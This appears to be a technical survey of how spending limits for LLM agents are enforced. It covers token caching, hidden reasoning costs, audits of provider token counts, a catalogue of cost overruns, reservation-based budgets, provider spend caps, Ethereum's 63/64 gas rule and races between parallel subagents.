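Many providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and cached. According to Khan, Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal rate for cached input. In the 100-call run, only 101,000 tokens of input are new, and the other 5,049,000 are repeats. If every repeat comes from the cache and storing it costs nothing extra, the input costs as much as 605,900 tokens at the normal rate, or $1.21 instead of $10.30.

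Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. With the caching discount, input for 100 calls costs 37 times as much as input for 10.

A token budget that counts cached and new input alike will stop an agent that has spent little money. A dollar budget avoids this if the software prices the two separately, as Zhang and colleagues do in part of their study. Anyone who plans a run assuming the cache will always work may pay several times as much for input when it doesn't.

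### When the meter misses part of the bill

The software around an agent normally gets the token count for a call from a usage report that the provider sends with the answer, but this report is sometimes incomplete. Khan cites four entries documenting missing usage figures in the issue tracker of Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents.

Cutting off a long answer to save money can leave the budget without a record of what the answer cost. Providers can stream an answer piece by piece and send the usage report at the end. If the software cancels the stream partway, the report may never arrive, although the provider may charge for the tokens it has already generated.

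If the software records a missing report as zero, the budget doesn't count the call, and the meter is no longer sound. It is safer to charge the call's maximum possible cost until the actual figure is available.

The software can also estimate the number of tokens itself, but it needs to know how the provider's tokenizer will split the text into tokens. For some complicated tool descriptions, Khan found that an estimate based on the text's length was too low by a factor of 1.88. A new tokenizer can make estimates wrong even if the text and the price per token stay the same. Providers may also add text to a request after the owner's software sends it, for instance by expanding tool descriptions. Khan recommends recording which tokenizer version each estimate is for and comparing the software's totals with the provider's bills.

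### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models generate text to work through a problem before they answer. Most major providers charge for this text as output but show users only the answer and perhaps a summary, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). One call in the paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At the prices in the example above, those tokens would cost 2.6 cents, as much as 13,000 input tokens.

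Reasoning tokens can be worth paying for. Ye and Tan gave a model fifty logic puzzles at three settings. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning, 76% with an average of 718 reasoning tokens, and 86% with an average of 1,519. The amount of reasoning is hard to predict from the length of the question, which makes the cost of each call less certain.

Khan writes that a cap on output tokens does not limit hidden reasoning, and recommends relying mainly on the provider's settings for reasoning effort. But a provider can define a cap to include reasoning, so owners should check whether theirs does.

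A meter that counts only the text it receives will miss the model's hidden reasoning. The provider's usage report includes that reasoning, but whoever runs the meter has to trust the provider's count.

### Auditing the provider's count

Several research groups have asked whether customers could detect a provider that overstated its token counts. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) separates two ways to inflate a bill. In token inflation, the provider adds hidden tokens that do not necessarily improve the answer. In call inflation, a service that runs a whole agent for the customer does the same with model calls, and the customer may not see how many the agent made. The paper argues that auditors should check whether the reported number of reasoning tokens is plausible for the question and answer, and whether those tokens contributed to the result. They would have to do so without seeing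 the full reasoning, which providers want to keep secret.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes a way to do this with a trusted third party as auditor. To verify the count, it turns the provider's tokens into numerical fingerprints and arranges them in a hash tree, which lets the auditor check individual entries against a fixed total. The auditor also measures how closely the hidden text relates to the task, to catch providers that pad the reasoning with filler. In experiments, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

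*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later examined three recent methods for such audits and found that a provider with ordinary commercial capabilities could get around them. In the most permissive setting, the provider could overstate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, turning an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Showing customers the full reasoning would help but would not solve the problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. This alone left room to overstate the count by 50.85%.

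Hoque and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that an auditor can inspect only what the provider supplies. They call for evidence outside the provider's control. Secure hardware could attest to what the model did, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party could rerun the request. Rerunning the request is close to what Ethereum does with every transaction.

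These papers show that a provider could inflate its counts, but they give no evidence that any provider does. If the provider reports the same inflated number that it bills, a dollar cap still limits what the owner pays, but the agent gets less work done before it stops.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan's catalogue, published in June 2026, contains 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects. He started with projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had an issue title in which a user complained about runaway costs. He then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates.

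The 110 entries consist of 63 overruns, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget feature, 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that owners could not properly observe | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
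| No usable budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The largest reported loss was about $2,150, which accounts for much of the catalogue's total. In another case, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code spent $235 in four days. Many software projects fixed their bugs quickly, some on the day of the report, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it.

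To test the classification, Khan had a second person label the entries without seeing the original labels. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of case, with disagreement on 12 of 113 ratings, but only 0.44 for the mechanism. The raters identified problems with observing costs fairly consistently (0.78), but Khan does not count retry loops, the largest group, among the reliably identified mechanisms. The exact order of the groups in the table therefore means little.

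The higher figure does not fully validate Khan's count of 63 confirmed overruns either. The raters sorted entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainer statements and feature requests, but the count comes from a separate grouping that does not match those labels one to one.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects, but not how often they happen. Khan selected projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and he had no count of the agents that ran without trouble. The catalogue also omits closed commercial products and incidents that nobody reported publicly. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then.

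Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to complaints about cost. He read 186 issues in full or in part, and 63 qualified, coincidentally the same number as in the main count. These came from 12 of the 20 projects. The main mechanisms appeared again, which makes it less likely that the original selection created the pattern. However, only one person classified these issues, and the result still gives no rate per agent or per run.

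### The $47,000 loop

The $47,000 bill that Ye and Tan cite is almost 22 times as large as the biggest loss in Khan's catalogue. They took the figure from a Tech Startups article of 14 November 2025. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, writes that the story first appeared on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes an account by GetOnStack, the company whose team ran the agents, so the story appears to come from the company itself.

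According to this account, the two agents belonged to a group of four working on market research. The loop began when one asked the other for help and the other asked it to clarify. The company gave its weekly costs as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the reported $47,000 unexplained in ZenML's summary.

GetOnStack also had a reason to tell the story, because it was developing a platform to prevent such failures. ZenML warns readers about the promotional purpose, though it considers the technical problems realistic. Anhaia calls the $47,000 figure real but traces it only to the Medium and Tech Startups articles. Later retellings, including Ye and Tan's, add no independent evidence, such as an invoice or a statement from the model provider. Two agents certainly could get stuck in this way, but GetOnStack is the only source for the amount.

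The same account describes a less famous overrun whose figures do agree. Agents loaded whole sets of documentation into their context for each request, so they used 45,000 tokens per request instead of the expected 1,000. Daily costs were also 45 times as high, at $1,350 instead of $30. A limit on the number of requests would not have caught this, because the overrun did not require more requests than planned.

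## Checking a limit before or after each model call

A limit in tokens or dollars would have caught GetOnStack's second overrun, but how far spending exceeds the limit depends on when the software checks it. The exact cost of a model call is known only after the call, so the software can check either what the agent has already spent or an upper bound on the next call's cost against the limit.

### One call under three limits

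Suppose an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and has spent 80,000. Its next call has 12,000 input tokens and may produce up to 10,000 output tokens.

A turn counter uses none of these numbers. If the agent has used 15 of its 20 turns, the software sends the call and may send four more after it.

Software that checks spending after each call also sends this call, because 80,000 is below 100,000, and the total can reach 102,000. A short answer can lead to a larger overshoot. If the model writes only 3,000 tokens, the total is 95,000 and the software sends another call. That call usually repeats the earlier context, so it has at least 15,000 input tokens and takes the total past 110,000. The last call always starts below the budget, so the overshoot is smaller than the number of tokens that call uses.

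Software that reserves the maximum before each call adds the 12,000 input tokens to the 10,000-token output limit and refuses to send the call, because the sum exceeds the 20,000 tokens left. The total stays at 80,000. A 3,000-token answer would have brought it to only 95,000, so the software can refuse a call that would have fit within the budget. The owner can sometimes avoid this by lowering the output limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the call needs at most 20,000 and just fits.

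### How a reservation works

Reservation works like Ethereum's up-front deduction, except that the software around an agent has to estimate the maximum cost, which depends on the provider's tokenizer and price list. Khan describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. **Estimate.** The software calculates an upper bound I on the input tokens and chooses a maximum M for the output tokens. If a and b are the prices of one input token and one output token, the call can cost at most r = I × a + M × b.
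2. **Set aside.** If r is more than the money available, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it moves r from the available money to the reserved money.
3. **Send.** The software sends the call with M as its output limit.
4. **Settle.** The provider reports the actual cost c. The software records c as spent and makes the remaining r − c available again. If the call fails, Khan's software counts the whole reservation as spent.

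At every moment,

budget = spent + reserved + available.

The same call would have gone ahead earlier in the run, with 60,000 tokens spent:

| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| After setting aside the maximum | 60,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| After a 3,000-token answer and settlement | 75,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

The second step keeps the available amount from falling below zero, so spent and reserved money together never exceed the budget. Spending therefore stays within the budget as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

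Khan's proof of this rests on four assumptions about the provider and the estimate:

- The estimate of the input is at least the number of tokens the provider bills.
- The provider bills no more output tokens than the limit sent with the call.
- The cost used for settlement is at least what the provider charges.
- Prices do not change during the run.

The software also has to send every call through the meter. It has to check the available money and set it aside in a single step, because otherwise subagents running in parallel can each be approved to spend the same money.

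An owner who doubts the provider's reports can do without the third assumption by counting every reservation as fully spent and never returning the unused part to the budget. The budget then runs out much sooner.

To test what happens when the third assumption fails, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a budget of 2 cents, using costs recorded from real calls. With truthful reports, no session went over budget. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions went over, and the average overshoot was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of about 138%. The software could not detect this because it received only the reported figures. Correcting its records against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot in the last case to 22.9%, although 593 sessions still went over.

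### Khan's spending-cap experiments

Khan tested six ways of enforcing a 2-cent cap on an agent that keeps retrying a failed step, a case from his catalogue of 63 overruns. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Three setups used the turn counters in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Two others checked the cost after each call, one with a cost-tracking function added to LangGraph and the other with LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an agent's calls on to the provider. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Khan's own software, which reserves the maximum cost before each call, did not exceed it in any of 30 runs.

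The 30 runs provide little more evidence than a single run would. Khan set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so the runs in each group were almost identical. Another 160 runs, with two models at four temperature settings, are better evidence for reservation. None exceeded the cap, and Khan found no calls that the software had wrongly refused.

A second experiment used a cap of $0.0054 and three other models, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

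| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost checked after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, cost checked after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's reservation | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The same turn limit could keep one model well under the cap and let another spend many times as much. CrewAI's five iterations cost about 0.4 cents on GPT-4o mini and 7.5 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The frameworks do not present these counters as spending caps, but Khan tested them because people in his catalogue had used them that way. CrewAI's failures with Llama show another weakness. The model wrote malformed tool requests, and the framework ran out of retries and stopped before the turn counter could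 take effect.

The checks after each call let through one call too many, and the cap was so small that a single call could exceed it by a large percentage. An overshoot of 68% was less than 0.4 cents, which would have been less than 0.1% of a $5 cap. The extra call costs more late in a long run, when the context is large. At $2 per million input tokens, a call that reads a million tokens costs $2 before the model writes anything.

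Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject programs that copy a budget or spend it twice. This made no difference for a single agent, since a four-line Python counter with the same estimator also stayed under the cap in all 30 runs. At a cap of 2 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5, both of these and Ye and Tan's software allowed one call and refused the second. The estimate did make a difference, because a Python version that Khan tried with a cruder estimator set aside too little for requests with tools. It spent 168% of the $0.0054 cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama.

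The 0% in the table is weak evidence for reservation, because the software kept within the cap by refusing every call. Khan's figures suggest that some of those refusals may have been mistaken. In a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, his software and Ye and Tan's both refused every call at the same cap. Khan explains that one call would have cost an estimated $0.003271, which he gives as 6.06 times the cap. But the cap was $0.0054, so the estimate was 61% of it and one call should have fit. A similar tenfold error in the software itself could also explain the refusals on Claude Haiku 4.5.

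### The price of caution

A reservation is usually much larger than the final cost, because it has to cover the longest possible answer and a margin for miscounted input. Khan compared three ways to estimate the input's size.

| Estimate | Reservation divided by actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text, with a fixed margin | 2.51 (median), 6.20 (mean) | Almost none |
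| Length of the text, with an adaptive margin | 2.11 (median) | Almost none |
| Exact count from the tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Over a run of 100 calls, exact counting would add between one and a half and three minutes.

Choosing the margin means judging how unusual the input may be. On one retry workload, Khan tried margins from 1 to 3 times the estimate, and none of the 75 runs went over the limit. The agent spent 60.1% of the reserved money at the smallest margin and 30.4% at the largest, so the larger margins tied up more money without preventing any overruns. Khan's default for Anthropic's models still doubles the estimate, to allow for the undercounts he found with complicated tool descriptions.

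When one agent makes one call at a time, the unused part of each reservation is returned after the call, so reserving too much mostly matters near the end of the budget. Khan connected his software to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more.

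The loss can be much larger when the budget is tight. Khan describes a run that cost $0.0054 over eight calls under LangGraph. With a cap of $0.0054, reservation stopped the agent after two calls. This agent was stuck in a loop, so stopping it early did no harm, but reservation would have stopped a useful task of the same size a quarter of the way through.

Agents that work in parallel hold several reservations at once. Khan calculates that an operator running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each would have to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. The $3,000 is the total reserved over the whole day. The amount held at any moment depends on how many calls are in progress and is likely to be far smaller. This amount matters most to operators who pay the provider in advance, since for those who pay afterwards a reservation is only an entry in their own records.

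### Why hidden reasoning breaks the guarantee

The calculation of r assumes that M limits everything the provider bills as output. This assumption is wrong when M excludes hidden reasoning, which according to Khan can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens and the software reserves 1 cent for an answer of up to 1,000 tokens. If the model uses all 1,000 and also generates 20,000 hidden tokens, the call costs 21 cents for output alone. The software detects the extra cost only when it settles the call, after the money has been spent.

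A provider's limit on reasoning tokens can restore the bound if the software includes that limit in the reservation. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents per call. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on workloads with extended reasoning, so the guarantee can tie up much more of the budget than the calls use.

An effort setting is less useful for this purpose. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists levels from "low" to "max" and explains that lower levels use fewer tokens. But a level does not cap the number of tokens, so the software cannot calculate a reservation from it.

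### Limits that providers enforce

A provider can enforce a limit on its own servers, where a faulty agent cannot skip the check. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* all describe comparing recorded spending with a cap. None of them mentions reserving the maximum cost of a call before the call runs.

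| Control | What it covers | At the limit | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's session budget | One session of a hosted agent | The session pauses before its next model request | One request per thread |
| OpenAI's spend alert | A month of API use | The owner gets a message and requests continue | Unlimited |
| OpenAI's hard spend limit | A month of API use by a project or organization | New requests fail | A small amount while the limit takes effect |
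| Google's project spend cap | A month of Gemini API use by a project | Use stops after a delay | About 10 minutes of spending |

All of these except the alert stop new work, but none guarantees an exact maximum. Anthropic calls its budget "hard" and gives the example of a session with a 50-cent limit that pauses at 53 cents. If several agents share the session, each has its own thread and can finish the request it has already started.

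The session budget counts model tokens, web searches at 1 cent each and running time at 8 cents an hour, all at list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before their actual bill does. A paused session keeps its history and files and resumes when the owner raises or removes the cap, so the agent doesn't have to start over after an early stop. Owners can attach a budget to a deployment, a stored setup that starts sessions, but the cap applies to each session separately. A deployment with a $20 budget that starts 100 sessions can spend $2,000 plus the overshoot.

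OpenAI's controls have changed over the years. Willison (2024) quoted a notice in OpenAI's settings that the service would reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly cap. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which requests continued past the budget. OpenAI now offers both a budget that doesn't stop requests and a hard limit, which the owner has to turn on. Anyone who set a budget under earlier rules may need to check which kind it is.

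A request that fails because of a hard limit returns error 429, which OpenAI also returns when an agent sends requests too quickly. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists more specific codes for an exhausted credit balance and for limits on an organization, a project or a single API key. Waiting and retrying can solve a rate-limit error, but not a spending error. An agent whose software treats every 429 alike may keep retrying requests that cannot succeed until someone raises the limit or a new month begins.

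With Google's delay of about 10 minutes, the overshoot is roughly what the agents spend in that time. The costliest week in GetOnStack's account came to $18,400, or about $18 every 10 minutes, so a cap with that delay would have prevented nearly all of the loss. However, a large group of agents spending $100 a minute could go $1,000 over.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps for individual services, including the Gemini API. The caps reset at the start of each budget period, usually a month. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit, because they must pay for whatever they use before the cap takes effect.

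### Limits in agent frameworks

All eight frameworks Ye and Tan compared had timeouts and iteration limits. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partially supported them. Ye and Tan found no cost budgets in any of the eight. Some other tools do have them, including Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude.

The SDK can limit turns and dollars, but by default it limits neither. It counts a round as a turn only if the agent uses tools in it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that runs some failing tests in its first turn, reads the code in its second and edits it in its third. With a limit of two turns, the agent would stop before editing the code, and the owner would still pay for the diagnosis.

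The dollar limit includes spending by subagents, and the SDK ends the run once total spending reaches it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a run that hits a $5 cap ends with a cost of $5 or more. The SDK estimates this cost from a built-in price list, and Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* says the estimate can differ from the bill if an old version of the SDK does not recognize a new model.

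When an application resumes an earlier session, the dollar limit does not count what that session already spent. Clearing the conversation also starts the budget over. An owner who wants to limit a day's work, or one long task spread over several runs, has to track total spending separately.

Docker's agent software checks its limits between turns. If a model is missing from its price list, such as one on a private server, the software counts that model's responses as costing nothing toward the cap and displays a warning. The owner can fix this by entering a price. Anthropic is stricter and doesn't let a hosted session start with a budget if any of its agents uses a model without a list price.

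In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) describes a library that counts each response against the budget after it arrives, then limits the next response to the number of tokens left. With 5,000 tokens left, the model can write at most 5,000 more, but that call's input also counts, so the run can exceed its budget by at most the input of the last call. This is a tight limit for an agent with a short context. Late in a long run, when repeated context makes up most of each call, it is only slightly better than checking after the call.

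## Dividing a budget among nested calls and subagents

An Ethereum contract that calls another contract cannot pass on all its gas. Under a rule that Buterin introduced in EIP-150, alongside the price rises of 2016, a contract with N gas left can give the called contract at most

N − floor(N/64),

where floor means rounding down. The gas it passes on comes out of its own balance, and it gets back whatever a successful call does not use.

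### The 63/64 rule

Suppose contract A has 6,400,000 gas left and passes as much as it can to contract B, which does the same with contract C. Ignoring the gas used by the calls themselves, the gas divides as follows.

| Contract | Receives or has | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,400,000 | 100,000 | 6,300,000 |
| B | 6,300,000 | 98,437 | 6,201,563 |
| C | 6,201,563 | 6,201,563 | Nothing |

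The amounts in the third column add up to the original 6,400,000. If C uses up its gas and fails, B has 98,437 gas left to record the failure or try something else, and A has 100,000 plus anything B returns. If A and B had passed on all their gas, they would run out at their next instruction, and C's failure would undo the whole transaction.

Buterin also changed what happens when a contract tries to pass on more gas than it has, which used to cause an out-of-gas error. Many contracts tried to pass on all their remaining gas minus 40, because a call used 40 gas. Once that charge rose to 700, the amount would have been too high and the calls would have failed. Under EIP-150, the machine instead lowers an excessive request to the maximum.

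### From a depth limit to a gas limit

Ethereum allows at most 1,024 nested calls. RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* explains that a caller could originally pass on all its gas and that calls used little of it. A chain of 1,024 calls at 40 gas each used only about 41,000 gas, so the limit was easy to reach. An attacker could nest calls almost to the limit and then call a victim's contract. The victim's next call would fail however much gas it had, and a contract that did not check for failure would continue as if the call had worked.

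EIP-150 left the limit of 1,024 in place but made it impossible to reach in practice, because each level has less gas than the one above. If every call costs 100 gas, today's price for calling the same contract again, a chain that starts with G gas can reach a depth of about

1 + log((G + 6,300) / 6,400) / log(64/63).

Ethereum's *EIP-7686*, a proposal for simpler memory limits, gives this formula for the maximum call depth and keeps the 63/64 rule because of it. The maximum depth is 537 with 30 million gas and about 500 with the most gas a single transaction can now use. Buterin put it at about 340 under the prices and block limit of 2016. Reaching a depth of 1,024 would take about 64 billion gas.

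The held-back share was originally meant to apply only to very deep call chains. Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) quotes an earlier proposal, EIP-114, which would have removed the call-depth limit of 1,024 and held back 1/64 of the gas only from that depth on. EIP-150 applies the rule to every call, so it also affects contracts that never come near the limit.

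EIP-150 makes gas limits harder to estimate. A wallet can run a transaction once and add up the gas it uses, but the limit must be higher, because callers must hold back gas they may never need. For work at the bottom of ten nested calls, the limit must be about 17% higher than the gas the work uses. For this reason, Rootstock, a blockchain tied to Bitcoin that runs Ethereum-style contracts, did not adopt EIP-150. Its developers proposed a variant that returns the held-back gas only at the end of the transaction, so a single run is enough to find the right limit.

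Silva and colleagues do not apply the 63/64 rule to Glamsterdam's separate meter for new state. A caller passes its whole reserve of state gas to the called contract. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Test State Gas CALL*, the unused part returns to the caller if the call succeeds. If the call fails, the reserve returns to its level before the call, because the machine has undone any new state.

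Only transactions with a gas limit above 16,777,216 have such a reserve. Smaller ones use ordinary gas for new state, so the held-back share covers less. The 100,000 gas that A keeps in the example can fill four empty storage slots at today's prices but none at the new prices, because filling one would take 97,920 gas for the new state alone and another 2,100 to reach the slot.

### When the inner call fails and the outer one succeeds

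The held-back share lets a caller keep running after a failed call, which is dangerous if the caller does not check whether the call worked. ConsenSys Diligence's *Griefing* gives the example of a relayer, a contract that carries out messages for users who have no ether to pay for gas. A user signs a message, and someone else, the forwarder, submits it and pays for the gas. The relayer marks the message as executed, so that nobody can submit it twice, and then calls the contract that does the work.

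Suppose the inner call needs 1,000,000 gas and the relayer has exactly that much left. The relayer can pass on only 984,375, so the inner call runs out and the machine undoes the call's changes. The relayer still has 15,625 gas, which is enough to finish. The transaction succeeds and the message counts as executed, so the user cannot submit it again. The relayer would have needed 1,015,873 gas for the inner call to succeed.

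A hostile forwarder gains nothing directly from this, but could block a user's messages at little cost. ConsenSys Diligence suggests that the user sign a minimum amount of gas along with the message, and that the inner contract refuse to run with less. This works only if the relayer removes its mark from the message after a refusal. If it ignores the refusal as it ignores other failed calls, the message is still lost. Another defense is for the relayer to accept messages only from trusted forwarders.

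A proposal reproduced on XIP Hub would build minimums into the call instruction. A call would fail before starting if the called contract would receive less than a fixed amount of gas, and the caller would always keep a second fixed minimum. These minimums would prevent calls with almost no gas, but they would not help a contract that needs a million units of gas.

### Five subagents and one balance

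An Ethereum contract waits while the contract it has called runs, so the two never spend gas at the same time. Subagents, however, often run in parallel, and can overspend a shared budget as a result. Suppose a parent agent has 50,000 tokens left and starts five subagents at once, each with a job that takes 20,000. The software for each subagent checks the shared balance before the job starts but records the spending only afterwards. Each check shows 50,000 tokens, so all five jobs run and use 100,000 tokens, twice the balance.

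If k subagents all check a shared balance of R before any of them records its spending, they can together spend up to k × R. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which parallel steps finish.

A lock on the shared counter prevents the race by letting only one subagent use the counter at a time. The software has to check the balance and reserve tokens before it releases the lock. The first two subagents then reserve 20,000 tokens each, and the software refuses the third because only 10,000 remain. The software should release the lock before the model call so that subagents don't have to wait for one another's answers.

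The parent can instead split its budget before it starts any subagents, subtracting each share from its own balance. The subagents then don't compete for a shared balance and can run on separate machines. But an equal split gives each only 10,000 tokens, too few for any of the jobs. The parent would do better to start two subagents with 25,000 each. If one leaves tokens unused, the other can't use them until the software returns them.

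A third remedy is to count every action against the budgets of the subagent and all the agents above it. The parent could then give each of its five subagents a cap of 25,000 tokens. The caps add up to 125,000, but every token also comes off the parent's 50,000, so the total can't exceed that. This suits a parent that cannot predict which subagent will need the most. The software still has to check and update all the balances in one step, or the same race can occur at the parent's counter.

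### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan reproduced the race with three subagents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each setup 30 times. Each subagent made one model call, which the software estimated would cost 0.031 cents. The actual cost was 0.023 cents in all but the last setup.

| Setup | Cap | Subagents allowed to run | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
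| Shared Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

*Caps and spending in thousandths of a cent.*

The race caused an overshoot every time, while none of the three disciplined designs overshot, including the split at both caps. But only the locked Python counter completed real work under a cap that the unlocked counter would have exceeded. With a cap of 60, the Rust split gave each subagent 20, which was less than the estimate, so it refused all three. With a cap of 100, even the unlocked counter would have stayed within budget. The locked Rust counter ran a much shorter prompt, and each call used only about 1 unit of budget, so three calls could not have come near 60. Its result shows only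 that the lock let one reservation through and refused the others.

The runs were almost identical, as in Khan's spending-cap tests, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice. Khan wrote the program containing the race himself, basing it on a pattern from 11 entries in his catalogue of overruns.

The locked counter was also stricter than necessary. The first subagent used 23, leaving 37, which would have covered another reservation of 31. But the software had already refused the other two subagents. If it had made them wait, it could have run a second one.

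A shared counter limits total spending but does not divide the budget fairly among subagents. In a separate test in the agent framework Rig, four subagents shared a 5-cent cap. They spent 4 cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another made only 2.

### What Rust's ownership rules add

A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. In Rust, each value has one owner, and the compiler can enforce this. Khan's library represents a budget as a value that the program cannot copy. Giving the budget to a subagent transfers ownership, and splitting it replaces the original with two parts that add up to the same amount.

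Khan translated the racy program into Rust in three ways. One version gave the same budget to two subagents, one tried to copy the budget, and one kept using the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. Python runs programs with the same mistakes, and the owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

If a Rust program accidentally discards a budget, that budget goes unspent, which is wasteful but safe. The library also restricts which parts of a program can create budgets. Otherwise, a subagent's code could ignore its share and create a new budget for itself.

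The compiler checks only the bookkeeping, so it cannot catch an estimate that is too low or code that calls the model without using the library. The guarantee also covers only one running program, so agents spread over several machines would need a shared reservation service, which Khan outlines but has not built. The guarantee is of little use to most current developers, since none of the 21 projects in his catalogue is written in Rust.

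### Charging ancestors and surviving crashes

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent as a process, which can start child processes. The system charges each action to the process that takes it and to every ancestor of that process. It counts model calls, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and several other resources.

The system can check a budget in two ways. A preflight check rejects an action that would exceed the budget but sets nothing aside, so two parallel actions could both pass even if the budget covers only one. A reservation prevents this by setting aside budget for each action. The system writes the reservation to a database before sending the request, so the record survives a crash.

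After a crash, the software cannot always establish whether a request went out. Zhang's system distinguishes three cases when it restarts:

- If it finds no record that it had prepared the request, it never sent one.
- If it finds a record and can establish that the request never started, it releases the reservation.
- If the request may have started, it treats the outcome as unknown. It charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and does not send the request again.

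Suppose the system reserved 22,000 tokens for a model call and crashed while waiting for the answer. If the call used 15,000 tokens, charging the full reservation would take 7,000 too many from the budget. Releasing the reservation would leave 15,000 tokens uncounted, and repeating the call could use another 15,000. Repeating a call to a tool that sends email or makes payments could send the same email or make the same payment twice. A call that timed out may still have run, so the system can resolve an unknown outcome only if it can ask the provider for evidence, such as a receipt.

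The system can also save an agent's state and later start a copy from it. If each copy kept its saved budget, an agent could get more budget by restoring itself. Zhang prevents this by reserving the copy's budget from its current parent's budget.

The system reserves tokens for each logical call, which may include several attempts to reach the provider. Zhang therefore warns that the counters do not match the exact number of requests or the bill.

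### Negative budgets in Concordat

Sikaroudi's library Concordat splits budgets by subtracting the child's share from the parent's balance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative shares, so a parent with 10,000 tokens could give a child −5,000 and end up with 15,000.

The two balances still added up to 10,000, so checking the sum would not have caught the error. The child could not spend anything, but nothing forced it to make up its deficit, and the parent could spend 5,000 tokens more than it had started with. Conservation therefore requires that the shares add up correctly and that none be negative. Khan's library avoids the problem by storing budgets as a number type that has no negative values.

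Sikaroudi fixed the flaw in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. That release also fixed a fault that let an agent continue after its dollar budget ran out. If a parent has a limit on a resource, the library requires its children to have one too. Otherwise, a parent with both a token and a dollar limit could start a child with only a token limit, and the child could spend any amount on paid tools.

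### Allocated and actual spending in Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan state conservation as a rule about consumption, requiring that the agents' combined use of each resource stay within the total budget. To apply it, they hold back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divide the rest either equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each agent's task, or according to what the agents request.

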